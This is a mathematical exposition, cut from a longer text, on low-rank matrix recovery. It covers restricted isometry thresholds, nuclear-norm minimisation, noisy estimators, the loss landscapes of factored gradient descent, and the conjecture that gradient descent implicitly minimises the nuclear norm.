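| 4r* | √3/2 ≈ 0.866 | 13.9 | 12.0 r*d |

By the same calculation, the original condition δ_{5r*} < 1/5 needs about 490 r*d measurements. Conditions of order k between 2r* and 4r* are the easiest to satisfy, and the number of measurements needed is lowest near k = 2.6r*, at about 11.1 r*d. Cai and Zhang made a similar comparison for sparse vectors, using a cruder probability bound, and found the minimum at t = 1.85, with t = 2 almost as good.

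The improvement comes mainly from a better way of dividing the tail. In the older proof, the first few blocks can contain a few large singular values, and bounding each block separately gives a much looser bound than necessary. Cai and Zhang replace the blocks with averages of sparse vectors. They prove that any vector whose entries are at most γ in absolute value, with absolute values summing to at most sγ, is a weighted average of vectors that have at most s nonzero entries and satisfy the same bounds.

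With this lemma, the proof for t > 1 is short. It follows *Low-rank matrix recovery via regularized nuclear norm minimization* (Wang, Zhang and Wang, 2019). Let R be the error again, let τ be the sum of its singular values beyond the r*-th, and let γ = τ/(k − r*). Fewer than k − r* of these tail values can exceed γ. Let s be the number that do, and let B be the part of R made up of their directions and the top r* directions. The remainder S has singular values of at most γ that sum to at most (k − r* − s)γ. By the lemma, S is an average, with weights p_i, of matrices S_i of rank at most k − r* − s. Each has ‖S_i‖_F² ≤ τ²/(k − r*), and any linear combination of B and one S_i has rank at most k.

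Now write δ for δ_k and consider

Σ_i p_i ( ‖A((1 + δ)B + δS_i)‖² − ‖A((1 − δ)B − δS_i)‖² ).

Expanding the squares gives 4δ⟨A(B), A(B + S)⟩, and B + S = R, so the expression is zero. Restricted isometry bounds it from below by

2δ(1 − δ²)‖B‖_F² − 2δ³τ²/(k − r*).

Because the nuclear norm did not rise, τ is at most the sum of the top r* singular values, and so at most √r* ‖B‖_F. Substituting this and dividing by 2δ leaves

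0 ≥ (1 − δ² t/(t − 1)) ‖B‖_F².

If δ² < (t − 1)/t, the bracket is positive, so B = 0 and the error vanishes. (If δ = 0, run the argument with a small positive number in its place.) ∎

The argument is valid for every t above 1, but below 4/3 it gives a lower threshold than necessary. If k is smaller than r*, the top r* directions alone have too high a rank for restricted isometry to apply. Zhang and Li therefore average over the head as well. *An Optimal Condition of Robust Low-rank Matrices Recovery* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives the matrix version, which splits k into a + b. It pairs every set of a directions from the head with tail pieces of rank b, and every set of b directions from the head with tail pieces of rank a. The unwanted terms cancel when these pairings are averaged with suitable weights.

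### What sharpness means

A threshold is sharp if no larger constant guarantees recovery at every rank. For any larger constant, there is a rank r*, possibly large, and a map satisfying the weaker condition for which minimising the nuclear norm fails to recover some matrix of rank r*. Many maps above the threshold still allow recovery.

The counterexamples all have the same form. Take a matrix M of rank r*, with all its nonzero singular values equal to 1, and a matrix N with rows and columns perpendicular to those of M. Let A remove the component along G = M − αN and leave everything else unchanged:

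A(X) = X − (⟨G, X⟩/‖G‖_F²) G.

Then A(G) = 0, so M and αN have the same measurements. Among low-rank matrices, A shrinks those best aligned with G the most, so κ_k is exactly 1/(1 − s_k), where s_k is the share of ‖G‖_F² that comes from the k largest singular values of G.

For t below 4/3, N also has r* singular values equal to 1, and α = 1. All 2r* singular values of G are then equal, so s_k = t/2. Converting κ_k = 2/(2 − t) to a restricted isometry constant gives exactly t/(4 − t). M and N have the same rank and the same measurements, so no method could determine which is the true matrix.

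At higher orders, minimising the nuclear norm can fail even when only one matrix of sufficiently low rank fits the measurements. Let the matrices be 17 by 17, let M have ones in the first five diagonal positions and N ones in the other twelve, and let α = 0.41. The map sends only multiples of M − αN to zero, so it loses just one of 289 dimensions, and M and αN have the same measurements. The nuclear norm of M is 5, but that of αN is 12 × 0.41 = 4.92, so the programme returns αN, which has rank 12, instead of M, which has rank 5. Under the best scaling, δ_10 is 0.713, just above the threshold of 0.707 for k = 2r*. Because δ_10 is below 1, M is the only solution of rank at most 5, and minimising the rank would recover it.

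### Noise, and a penalty in place of a constraint

Real measurements contain errors, so that b = A(M) + ξ. Forcing X to fit b exactly would then fit the noise too. Candès and Plan analyse two alternatives. Both depend on the noise through the number

λ_0 = ‖Σ_i ξ_i A_i‖_op.

The constrained estimator, called the matrix Dantzig selector, minimises ‖X‖_nuc over all X for which the operator norm of Σ_i (⟨A_i, X⟩ − b_i) A_i is at most λ. The penalised estimator, the matrix LASSO, minimises

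½ ‖A(X) − b‖² + λ ‖X‖_nuc.

If λ is a suitable multiple of λ_0, both have a Frobenius error of order √r* λ. For standard Gaussian measurement matrices and independent noise of standard deviation σ, this error is of order σ√(r*(d1 + d2)/m), and no estimator can improve on its worst-case value by more than a constant factor. If M is only approximately of rank r*, Cai and Zhang's bounds for constrained estimators include an extra term proportional to the sum of M's singular values beyond the r* largest, divided by √r*.

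For the penalised estimator Candès and Plan needed δ_{4r*} < 0.191, less than half their threshold for the constrained one. The reason lies in the comparison of head and tail. Let E be the error of the estimate, h the sum of its top r* singular values and τ the sum of the rest. Provided that M satisfies the constraint, the constrained estimate has a nuclear norm no larger than that of M, so τ ≤ h as before. The penalised estimate can accept a larger nuclear norm in exchange for a better fit to noisy data. Comparing its objective value with that of M gives only

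λ(τ − h) ≤ λ_0(τ + h), so that τ ≤ h (λ + λ_0)/(λ − λ_0).

With the usual choice λ = 2λ_0, the factor is 3. The tail in the sharp argument can then be three times as large, which lowers the threshold from 0.707 to 0.316 at order 2r* and from 0.866 to 0.5 at order 4r*.

Zhang gives an example where the nuclear norm does increase, using the 3 by 3 map discussed earlier, which has δ_2 = 2/3. The true matrix is diag(21, 0, 0) and the noise is diag(−7, 1, 1), for which λ_0 = 1.

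| λ | Penalised estimate | Its nuclear norm | Its error | Error of constrained estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | diag(6, 9, 9) | 24 | 19.7 | 1.5 |
| 3 | diag(9, 6, 6) | 21 | 14.7 | 3 |
| 5 | diag(15, 0, 0) | 15 | 6 | 6 |
| 10 | diag(10, 0, 0) | 10 | 11 | 11 |

At λ = 2 the penalised estimate has a larger nuclear norm than M. Its error is diag(−15, 9, 9), with head h = 15 and tail τ = 18. The inequality τ ≤ h is therefore false here, so no proof for the penalised estimator can rely on it.

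Wang and colleagues had already reached the threshold √((t − 1)/t) for the penalised estimator, but their error bound depends on the total length ‖ξ‖ of the noise. In the Gaussian setting, this bound stays at order σ regardless of the number of measurements. In August 2026 Zhang proved that the full sharp curve applies to the penalised estimator, with the optimal error of order √r* λ. Zhang measures how far the tail exceeds the head and makes this excess small by choosing a larger λ. The factor (λ + λ_0)/(λ − λ_0) approaches 1 as λ grows, so for any map below the threshold, it is enough to set λ to a sufficiently large multiple of λ_0.

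That multiple grows without limit as δ_k approaches the threshold, and the constants are large even well below it. For δ_{2r*} = 1/2, the theorem requires λ ≥ 7.5λ_0 and bounds the error by about 955√r* λ. In the 3 by 3 example, λ must therefore be at least about 36, but the estimate is already the zero matrix from λ = 20 onwards. The numerical bounds are too loose to use, so the result is valuable for showing how the error scales with rank, dimension and number of measurements.

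Zhang's theorem also covers the factored problem. Because the nuclear norm is the smallest possible half-sum of squared factor norms, minimising

½ ‖A(UV^T) − b‖² + (λ/2)(‖U‖_F² + ‖V‖_F²)

over factors with r columns is the same as solving the matrix LASSO with the added restriction that the rank is at most r. The proof compares the estimate only with M, which satisfies this restriction whenever r ≥ r*. The condition on A and the error bound are therefore the same for every search rank from r* up to full width, and extra columns do not increase the number of measurements required. All this concerns the global minimum, however, and the theorem gives no way to find it. Gradient descent might stop at a worse local minimum.

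### Completion under incoherence

None of these thresholds applies to matrix completion, which does not satisfy restricted isometry at any order. It also fails the exact condition of Oymak and colleagues, because a matrix whose only nonzero entry is unobserved has a single nonzero singular value. A guarantee must therefore be for one fixed, incoherent M whose observed entries are chosen at random.

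Candès and Recht proved the first such guarantee. For a d by d matrix whose rank is not too large, it needs a number of entries of order d^1.2 r* log d. Later proofs reduced this to the form that is now standard. Suppose M is incoherent in the sense defined earlier, with constants μ for its row and column spaces and μ_1 for the entries of PQ^T. If one observes

m ≥ C max(μ, μ_1²) r*(d1 + d2) log²(d1 + d2)

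entries in uniformly random positions, nuclear-norm minimisation recovers M exactly with high probability, where C is a constant. Apart from the logarithms and the coherence, this is proportional to the number of degrees of freedom.

The proof constructs a certificate of the kind described above. In matrix completion, the combinations of measurement matrices are the matrices with zeros in the unobserved positions. The certificate must therefore be zero in those positions, agree with PQ^T on the tangent space at M, and have operator norm below 1 on the rest. If M is incoherent, PQ^T has no very large entries, and a random sample of positions nearly preserves lengths on the tangent space. A small W can then correct for the missing entries.

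The two-by-two case shows what goes wrong without this. If a rank-1 matrix is missing one entry and the diagonally opposite entry is not zero, the certificate exists exactly when the missing entry is no larger in absolute value than the opposite one. Nuclear-norm minimisation therefore fails to recover [1 2; 2 4] when the 4 is missing, because 4 is larger than 1, but succeeds when only the 1 is missing.

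### Recovery outside these conditions

Restricted isometry guarantees recovery of every matrix of rank r* with the same map, which is more than most applications need. For 50 by 51 matrices of rank 2, a Gaussian map needs at least about 1,130 measurements to satisfy any condition on the sharp curve, nearly twice the 595 that are enough to recover one fixed matrix.

The conditions are also hard to check for a given map, because doing so is no easier than minimising the rank. Recht and colleagues can guarantee recovery only for maps drawn from certain random families, but in applications such as control design, the problem's structure determines the measurements. A certificate is easier to check, but it shows only that a matrix has the smallest nuclear norm, not that the matrix is M.

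Even for recovery of all low-rank matrices at once, restricted isometry is stronger than necessary. If we multiply the first measurement of a map that satisfies the sharp condition by 1,000, exactly the same matrices fit the data, so without noise the convex programme returns the same answer. But A now stretches rank-1 matrices that the first measurement detects far more than it stretches those the measurement misses. This makes κ_1 very large, and rescaling the whole map cannot fix it. The change does affect gradient descent on the squared loss, because the squared error in the first measurement now has a million times its previous weight.

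## When every local minimum of the factored problem is close to the true matrix

Minimising the nuclear norm is convex, so any point where a local method converges is a global minimum. The factored loss is not convex in U and V, so gradient descent could in principle stop at a pair whose product is not M. Under restricted isometry of high enough order, however, no such pair exists, and a local method recovers M whenever it converges, wherever it starts.

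Gradient descent can only stop where the gradient is zero, but not every such point is a minimum. For example, the gradient is zero at U = V = 0 for any data. Moving from there to a small pair (D, F) changes the loss, to leading order, by −⟨Σ_i b_i A_i, DF^T⟩. This is negative if D and F point along the top singular vectors of Σ_i b_i A_i. Zero is therefore a saddle, and gradient descent from a random start avoids ending there.

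A second-order critical point is one where the gradient is zero and the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, has no negative eigenvalue. Every local minimum is such a point, but not every such point is a local minimum. For example, the function −x⁴ has zero first and second derivatives at x = 0, which is its maximum. Convergence theorems for gradient descent and similar methods guarantee only a second-order critical point, so McRae and Zhang ask when all of these points are good estimates of M. When they are, the loss landscape is called benign. A false local minimum is one whose factors do not multiply to M even though the data have no noise.

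### The theorem and its two error terms

Bhojanapalli, Neyshabur and Srebro gave the first guarantee of this kind, for symmetric products UU^T with δ_{4r} < 1/5. In *Sharp Global Guarantees for Nonconvex Low-Rank Matrix Recovery in the Overparameterized Regime* (2021), Zhang gave the sharp constant, again for symmetric products and without noise. In April 2026, McRae and Zhang extended this result to general products UV^T, noisy data and a loss with the penalty (λ/2)(‖U‖_F² + ‖V‖_F²), for any λ ≥ 0.

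Suppose that r ≥ r* and that, for some k ≥ r + r*,

δ_k < δ_crit = 1/(1 + √(r*/r)).

Then every second-order critical point satisfies

‖UV^T − M‖_F ≤ [6√r* λ + √(r + r*) · max(λ_0 − λ, 0)] / (δ_crit − δ_k),

where λ_0 = ‖Σ_i ξ_i A_i‖_op measures the noise, as before. With no noise and no penalty, both terms vanish and every second-order critical point has the product M.

The term with √r* λ is shrinkage error. If A is the identity and there is no noise, the penalised solution subtracts λ from every singular value of M that is larger than λ, which alone gives an error of √r* λ. The other term is excess noise, which remains when the penalty is too weak. At λ = 0 it is of order √(r + r*) λ_0, so extra columns make the estimate more sensitive to noise. Once λ reaches λ_0, the excess noise term disappears and the error has the same rate as the convex matrix LASSO at every search rank the theorem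 covers.

McRae and Zhang show with a small example that the error itself, not only the bound, can grow with r. Let A be the identity again, let M have r* singular values equal to 1, and choose the noise so that the data matrix has r singular values equal to 1 and its rows and columns are perpendicular to those of M. The only global minimum is 1 − λ times the data matrix, and its error is √(r* + (1 − λ)² r). For r* = 1 and r = 24, the error is 5 without a penalty and 1 with λ = λ_0 = 1. The theorem's bounds do not reflect this benefit at moderate ranks, because the constant 6 makes the bound at λ = λ_0 smaller than the bound at λ = 0 only when r is above 35r*.

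For any λ > 0, the penalty also balances the factors, meaning that U^T U = V^T V wherever the gradient is zero. Let G be the matrix of collected errors. A zero gradient means GV = −λU and G^T U = −λV. Multiplying the first equation by U^T and the transpose of the second by V gives λU^T U = −U^T GV = λV^T V. Earlier proofs ruled out unbalanced factors by adding the term ‖U^T U − V^T V‖_F² to the loss, and the best of them required δ_k < δ_crit/2. McRae and Zhang's proof works without the extra term and without halving the threshold.

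### Why a false minimum must use every column

The main idea of the proof is visible in the symmetric case without noise or penalty. Let X = UU^T, let E = X − M be the error, and let G = Σ_i ⟨A_i, E⟩ A_i, so that ⟨G, E⟩ = ‖A(E)‖². At a second-order critical point, GU = 0 and

⟨G, DD^T⟩ + ½ ‖A(UD^T + DU^T)‖² ≥ 0

for every direction D. The proof tests this inequality on directions that would add a missing part of M to the weakest column of U.

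Take D = vw^T, where v is perpendicular to the columns of U and w is the unit vector for which Uw is shortest. The squared length of Uw is σ_r(X), the r-th largest eigenvalue of X. The matrix UD^T + DU^T has rank at most 2 and squared norm 2σ_r(X)‖v‖², so with δ = δ_{r+r*} the inequality becomes

v^T G v ≥ −(1 + δ) σ_r(X) ‖v‖².

Now project M onto the directions perpendicular to the columns of U, and write the result as a sum of terms v_j v_j^T. Let t be its trace. Because GU = 0, only this part of M contributes to ⟨G, M⟩, and X contributes nothing to ⟨G, X⟩. Adding the inequalities for all the v_j gives

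(1 − δ) ‖E‖_F² ≤ ‖A(E)‖² = −⟨G, M⟩ ≤ (1 + δ) σ_r(X) t.

A false solution must therefore have a large σ_r(X), which means that all r columns are in substantial use. But this also makes the error large. If M lies entirely outside the column space of U, for instance, then

‖E‖_F² = ‖X‖_F² + ‖M‖_F² ≥ r σ_r(X)² + t²/r* ≥ 2√(r/r*) σ_r(X) t.

The outer inequality holds for every M, though the general case takes more work. Combining it with the previous line forces E = 0 whenever (1 + δ)/(1 − δ) < 2√(r/r*). The full proof gives different weights to the parts of E inside and outside the space that U can reach to first order, which raises the limit to

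κ_{r+r*} < 1 + 2√(r/r*).

Under the best scaling of A, this is the same condition as δ_{r+r*} < δ_crit. ∎

Even without restricted isometry, the argument shows that a local minimum X fits the data exactly if the columns of U are linearly dependent, because σ_r(X) is then zero and so A(E) = 0. Shi and Ma (2026), in *Over-parameterization Is Neither Robust nor Fragile in Matrix Sensing*, use the noisy version, where such a point is a global minimum over all positive semidefinite matrices. At full width, where r equals the side of the matrix, a U with independent columns is invertible, so GU = 0 gives G = 0. Every local minimum of a full-width factorisation therefore fits the data, whatever the measurements. McRae and Zhang note the same for UV^T once r reaches the smaller dimension.

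### A looser threshold at a higher order

The threshold is 1/2 when the search rank r equals the true rank r*, and it rises to 2/3 at r = 4r*. The order r + r* at which the condition must hold also rises, so the higher threshold is not necessarily an advantage for larger factors. The last column below uses the earlier calculation for large Gaussian maps, where d is the larger dimension.

| Search rank r | Order r + r* | Threshold for δ | Equivalent κ | Gaussian measurements needed |
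|---|---|---|---|---|
| r* | 2r* | 0.5 | 3 | 27.9 r*d |
| 2r* | 3r* | 0.586 | 3.83 | 28.7 r*d |
| 4r* | 5r* | 0.667 | 5 | 34.3 r*d |
| 9r* | 10r* | 0.75 | 7 | 49.1 r*d |
| 16r* | 17r* | 0.8 | 9 | 68 r*d |

For Gaussian measurements, as r grows, the looser constant at first barely makes up for the higher order and soon fails to. The corresponding number for nuclear-norm minimisation at order 2r* was 11.7 r*d. Zhang draws the same contrast with the global minima of the penalised loss, for which extra columns require no further measurements, whereas a guarantee for all second-order critical points requires measurements in proportion to r.

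Extra columns help when the isometry constants do not grow with the order. Zhang's 2021 paper contains a map on 4 by 4 matrices whose isometry constant is 1/2 at every relevant order. With r = r* = 1, stochastic gradient descent failed in 11 of 100 runs because it converged to a false minimum. With r = 2, the false minimum was gone and all 100 runs succeeded. Extra columns might also help when δ_{2r*} lies between 0.5 and 0.707. Nuclear-norm minimisation, a convex method, recovers M in this range, but the factored problem with r = r* may have false minima. McRae and Zhang point out that r = 6r* would be enough if δ_{7r*} were still no larger than 0.707.

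### How a larger search rank creates a false minimum

The constants need not stay flat, and McRae and Zhang construct maps for which adding columns turns a benign landscape into a bad one. A small instance uses 5 by 5 matrices. Let M have a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere, so r* = 1, and let

K = diag(1/√2, −1/√8, −1/√8, −1/√8, −1/√8),

which has Frobenius norm 1. Choose A so that

‖A(X)‖² = ‖X‖_F² − (5/6)⟨K, X⟩².

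This map is invertible, so M is the only matrix, of any rank, that fits the data. As in the counterexamples for nuclear-norm minimisation, κ_k depends on the share s_k of ‖K‖_F² that comes from the k largest singular values. Here κ_k = 1/(1 − 5s_k/6).

| Search rank r | κ at order r + 1 | Theorem needs κ below | False minimum? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.09 | 3 | No |
| 2 | 2.67 | 3.83 | No |
| 3 | 3.69 | 4.46 | No |
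| 4 | 6 | 5 | Yes |
| 5 | 6 | 5.47 | No |

The false minimum at r = 4 is

X = diag(0, 5/14, 5/14, 5/14, 5/14),

with each of the four columns of U = V along a different one of the last four coordinates. It misses M completely. The error matrix G is zero except for −2/7 in the top left corner. Since U and V have zeros in their first rows, GV and G^T U vanish and the gradient is zero. The loss is 1/7.

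Gradient descent can't add the missing entry because every path to M raises the loss at first. Suppose we put a small number s in the first row of one column of both U and V. The top left entry of the product becomes s², which lowers the loss by (2/7)s². But that column already contains √(5/14) in another row, so the product also gets two unwanted off-diagonal entries of size √(5/14) s. These raise the loss by (5/14)s², which is more than the decrease. All four columns already contain such an entry, so the loss rises whichever one we use.

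A fifth column of zeros would remove the obstacle. Putting s in its first row creates the entry s² in the product without changing any other entry, and the loss falls. This is why r = 5 has no false minimum even though the isometry condition fails there. Adding a column of zeros also provides a practical test, which Zhang traces to Journée, Bach and colleagues. After reaching a second-order critical point, one adds the column to both factors and checks whether the Hessian now has a negative eigenvalue. If it does, the descent continues from there with the larger factors. If it does not, the product is a global minimum of the convex problem.

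By changing the constants, McRae and Zhang can make δ_{2r*} as small as they like and still produce a false minimum at some larger r. Nuclear-norm minimisation and the factored problem with r = r* then both succeed by a wide margin, so the false minimum is due only to the extra columns. These examples show that the theorem's conditions on the constant and on the order are sharp. However, the maps are constructed to produce false minima, and one might expect random measurements to behave better.

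McRae and Zhang tested this in their 50 by 51 simulation with 475 Gaussian measurements. They drew 50 maps and, for each search rank, minimised the factored loss with a second-order Newton trust-region algorithm, starting from random factors. At r = 2 they saw a benign landscape. At slightly larger r some runs ended at false minima, but these disappeared as r increased further. The 5 by 5 example shows the same sequence.

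The theorem explains none of the three stages, because these maps are far from meeting its condition even at r = 2. Counting dimensions gives a partial explanation for large r. Bhojanapalli, Boumal and colleagues proved that once r exceeds about √(2m), here 30, the loss has no false minima after almost any small linear perturbation. At full width, it has none even without the perturbation.

McRae and Zhang used a penalty of λ = 0.0001, because without one the global minimum would not be unique. At full width, every second-order critical point of the penalised loss is a minimum of the convex matrix LASSO, and with so small a λ this is nearly the solution of smallest nuclear norm. The explicit penalty therefore determines the solution in this regime, so the return to small errors at large r does not show that gradient descent is biased towards the true matrix, either. Testing the implicit bias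 of the method itself would require an experiment without the penalty.

### Rank-one measurements and nonnegative factors

For rank-one measurements a_i^T M b_i, the landscape theorem that McRae proved in September 2026 replaces restricted isometry with the two weaker bounds described earlier. Let α be the smallest value of ‖A(X − M)‖²/‖X − M‖_F² over matrices X ≠ M of rank at most r, and let β be the largest value of ‖A(H)‖²/‖H‖_F² over nonzero H in the tangent space. Without noise, every second-order critical point has the product M if

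β/α < 6/(√5 + 2) ≈ 1.42.

The proof tests the Hessian in the direction that leads straight from the current factors to the closest factors of M. For balanced factors, which one can assume here, this gives

3 ‖A(X − M)‖² ≤ ½ ‖A(H)‖²,

for a particular H in the tangent space with ‖H‖_F² ≤ (√5 + 2)‖X − M‖_F². If X ≠ M, the two isometry bounds turn this into 3α ≤ ½(√5 + 2)β, which contradicts the assumption.

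The limit of 1.42 is much stricter than the 3 allowed under restricted isometry at r = r*, and it does not loosen as r grows. But random rank-one measurements satisfy it with high probability once m is a large enough multiple of r(d1 + d2) log(d1 + d2). For r close to r*, this number of measurements is within a logarithmic factor of the number of degrees of freedom. The result does not cover matrix completion, where α can be zero. Existing landscape guarantees for completion apply to an objective with an added penalty that keeps the factors incoherent.

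The theory also fails for nonnegative factors, which are common in clustering and image analysis. *Nonnegative Low-rank Matrix Recovery Can Have Spurious Local Minima* (Zhang, 2026) shows that if every entry of U must be at least zero, false minima exist for some maps with arbitrarily small positive isometry constants, at any search rank. In the simplest case, u = (u_1, u_2) and (1, 0) generates the true matrix. The false minimum is at (0, a) for some small positive a, where a small step lowers the loss only if it makes u_1 negative. The constraint blocks such steps. Without it, gradient descent would reach (−1, 0), which generates the same matrix as (1, 0).

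Reducing the parameter *a* brings the isometry constant arbitrarily close to zero, but the false minimum remains. The landscape is reliably benign only if the true rank is 1 and the measurements preserve lengths exactly. When the true rank is 2 or more, false minima can occur even if every entry is observed. The usual projected gradient methods still often work well on such problems, so a benign landscape cannot explain their success in general.

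### What is left for gradient descent to select

When the theorem of McRae and Zhang applies and there is no noise, the product of the factors is M at every second-order critical point. Gradient descent, or any other optimiser, therefore recovers M if it reaches such a point, regardless of whether it starts near zero, how large its steps are, or whether it is biased towards small norm or low rank. Implicit bias does not affect the result, so experiments in this regime cannot be used to distinguish between the proposed descriptions of that bias.

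The theorem gives one worst-case error for all second-order critical points, but Shi and Ma find that points with the same search rank can react differently to noise. In their bound for a point X of full rank r, the sensitivity is larger when G has an eigenvalue outside the column space of X that is strongly negative relative to the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of X. The proof above compares the same two quantities. By steering the optimisation path towards less sensitive points, Shi and Ma reduced the measured sensitivity by 18–29% for measurement maps that treat all directions alike, with no loss of accuracy.

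Without noise, gradient descent selects among solutions only when the search rank r is large enough that matrices other than M also fit the data. If δ_{r+r*} is below 1 but above the threshold, M is still the only matrix of rank at most r that fits, but the factored problem may have false local minima. In the 50 by 51 example, matrices of rank 4 have 388 degrees of freedom and those of rank 5 have 480. There are 475 measurements, so other solutions should be expected from about r = 5.

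At full width, restricted isometry would have to hold for all matrices, which is impossible with fewer measurements than entries. Yet local methods fit the data most easily at this width, because every second-order critical point has zero loss. These points include factorisations of every matrix that fits the measurements, and nearly all of those matrices differ from the true matrix. They all have the same loss, so which one gradient descent returns depends on its starting point and path.

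## The conjecture that gradient descent minimises the nuclear norm

Gradient descent on the entries of X, starting from zero, ends at the solution with the smallest Frobenius norm, because every update is a combination of the measurement matrices A_i. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) point out in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* that this holds for any step sizes that lead to a solution, with momentum, and when each step uses only some of the measurements. *From Approximation to Emergence* shows that adding the penalty (λ/2)‖X‖_F² to the loss and letting λ shrink to zero gives the same matrix.

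In 2017 Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured that gradient descent on the factors finds the solution with the smallest nuclear norm, rather than the smallest Frobenius norm.

### How the product moves

For X = UU^T, gradient flow on the factor moves the product according to

dX/dt = −GX − XG,

where G is the combination of the A_i weighted by the current errors. Under gradient flow on X itself, the velocity −G always lies in the space spanned by the A_i. Here it lies in the space spanned by the matrices A_iX + XA_i, which changes as X moves. The path is therefore no longer confined to a fixed flat space, and the argument from Pythagoras fails.

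Belabbas (2020), in *On implicit regularization*, also notes that X remains positive semidefinite under this flow and that its rank never exceeds its initial rank. The flow could not reach most solutions from a low-rank start, which is why the conjecture requires a full-rank start.

### The experiments behind it

Besides the rank-2 matrix with 300 measurements, Gunasekar and colleagues tried to reconstruct two other 50 by 50 positive semidefinite matrices. One also had 300 measurements, but its eigenvalues decayed gradually, with the kth proportional to 1/k^1.5. The other had rank 2 and only 25 measurements, far too few to recover it. They varied the width of U up to 50, started from factors of Frobenius norm 10⁻⁴ or 1, and used either a fixed step size of 10⁻³ or a line search. They averaged the results over three random starts.

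At large widths the training loss reached zero in all three settings. With the small initialisation and small steps, the nuclear norm of the result was close to the smallest possible value, which the team computed separately. Reconstruction was also good for the matrix with decaying eigenvalues. With 25 measurements it was poor, but the nuclear norm was still low. The team also deliberately built a bad starting point from a solution found by gradient descent on X. From there, gradient descent on the factors fitted the data but did not recover the matrix.

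In further runs, they used a numerical solver for gradient flow and tried matrix completion, including cases where a few rows and columns supplied most of the observed entries. In some of these runs, the solution's nuclear norm was visibly above the minimum. They listed three possible causes: the initialisation was not small enough, the solver was inaccurate, or the conjecture held only approximately.

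The gap also appears in their test on MovieLens, a table of about 100,000 film ratings from 943 users:

| Method | Nuclear norm | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-norm minimisation | 8,391 | 0.288 |
| Gradient descent on the factors | 8,876 | 0.263 |
| Gradient descent on X | 20,912 | 1.000 |

Factored descent came within 6% of the minimum, and its predictions were better than those of the minimiser.

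The most systematic test covered 3 by 3 symmetric matrices with four of the six distinct entries observed. The 15 ways to choose the four positions and ten possible values for each entry gave 150,000 problems. The team discarded those with no positive semidefinite completion and ran gradient flow on the rest. Most results from starts of norm 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁵ had nearly minimal nuclear norm, and numerical error could account for the largest deviations. Results from a start of norm 1 agreed less well with the conjecture.

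### The exact statement

Suppose the flow starts at X(0) = α²W, where W is any full-rank positive semidefinite matrix, and converges to X_∞(α). The conjecture is that if X_∞(α) approaches a limit X̂ as α shrinks to zero, and A(X̂) = b, then X̂ has the smallest nuclear norm of all positive semidefinite solutions of A(X) = b.

The order of the limits matters. Gradient flow first runs to the end from a start of positive size, and then that size shrinks to zero. The conjecture requires infinitesimal steps and a U with as many columns as rows, since with fewer columns UU^T could not have full rank. It also assumes separately that the limit exists and that it fits the data. The assumption of fit is mild, because at full width every local minimum has zero loss if any solution exists.

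For general matrices, the conjecture applies to the stacked problem, where the smallest trace of WW^T is twice the smallest nuclear norm of UV^T. In the two-by-two example, the conjecture therefore predicts x = 4 for UU^T and x = 1 for UV^T. The stacked starting point must also have full rank, which requires at least d1 + d2 columns, here four.

### One measurement

The case m = 1 can be solved completely. Let A be symmetric with eigenvalues a_1 > a_2 ≥ … ≥ a_d, where a_1 > 0, and let the observed number b be positive. Start from U = αI, so X(0) = α²I. With the error ρ = ⟨A, X⟩ − b, the flow is dX/dt = −ρ(AX + XA), and its solution is

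X(t) = α² exp(2s(t)A), where s(t) = −∫ρ dt.

The matrix exponential keeps the eigenvectors of A and exponentiates the eigenvalues, so X has the eigenvalue x_k = α² exp(2s a_k) along the k-th eigenvector v_k. X fits the data when Σ a_k x_k = b. This sum increases with s, and ds/dt = b − Σ a_k x_k, so s converges to the one value at which X fits the data.

For small α, s must become large before X can fit. Eliminating s gives

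x_k = x_1^(a_k/a_1) · α^(2(1 − a_k/a_1)).

For k ≥ 2 the power of α is positive, so x_k vanishes as α → 0. The limit is X̂ = (b/a_1) v_1v_1^T, with trace b/a_1. Any positive semidefinite X that fits has b = ⟨A, X⟩ ≤ a_1 · trace(X), so none has a smaller trace. ∎

An example from *From Approximation to Emergence* has A = diag(1, 2) and b = 1, so the diagonal entries must satisfy X_11 + 2X_22 = 1. The formula gives:

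| Method and start | X_11 | X_22 | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow on X from zero | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Flow on U, α = 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Flow on U, α = 0.1 | 0.068 | 0.466 | 0.534 |
| Flow on U, α = 0.01 | 0.007 | 0.496 | 0.504 |
| Flow on U, limit α → 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

From the large start, factored descent ends with a larger nuclear norm than descent on X.

Convergence is much slower if the top two eigenvalues are close. For a 2 by 2 matrix A with a_2 = 0.9a_1 and b = a_1, the smallest trace is 1. At α = 10⁻⁴, the flow ends with eigenvalues of about 0.874 and 0.140. The trace is 1.4% above the minimum, but the matrix is 19% away from the minimiser in Frobenius norm. So a nearly minimal nuclear norm in an experiment does not mean that gradient descent has nearly found the minimiser.

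### Measurement matrices that commute

Gunasekar and colleagues proved the conjecture for starting points X(0) = α²I when the symmetric matrices A_i commute (A_iA_j = A_jA_i for every pair) and therefore share a set of orthonormal eigenvectors v_k.

The proof begins with an explicit solution. Let s_i(t) be minus the integral of the i-th error up to time t, and let S = Σ s_i A_i. Then dS/dt = −G. Because G commutes with S, exp(S) has the derivative −G exp(S), as it would for ordinary numbers, and the flow is

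X(t) = α² exp(2S(t)).

The m numbers s_i thus determine X, however complicated its history. The path stays on an m-dimensional surface, whereas gradient descent on X itself stays in a flat space.

Next, let the start shrink. Write β = log(1/α), and read off the s_i at a time late enough that X is within α of its final value. Put ν_i = s_i/β and C = Σ ν_i A_i. If c_k is the eigenvalue of C along v_k, then x_k = exp(2β(c_k − 1)), or

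c_k = 1 + log(x_k)/(2β).

As α → 0, β grows without limit. Where X̂ has a positive eigenvalue, log(x_k) stays bounded and c_k approaches 1. Where X̂ has a zero eigenvalue, x_k eventually falls below 1, so c_k is less than 1.

This is enough for optimality. If Y is any positive semidefinite solution, then ⟨C, Y⟩ = Σ ν_i b_i = ⟨C, X̂⟩, because Y and X̂ have the same measurements. The right-hand side approaches the trace of X̂. The left-hand side is at most the largest eigenvalue of C times the trace of Y, and no eigenvalue of C exceeds 1 in the limit. So trace(X̂) ≤ trace(Y). ∎

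In the limit, C serves as the dual certificate for nuclear-norm minimisation. Its eigenvalues only need to be bounded above here because the competing matrices are all positive semidefinite.

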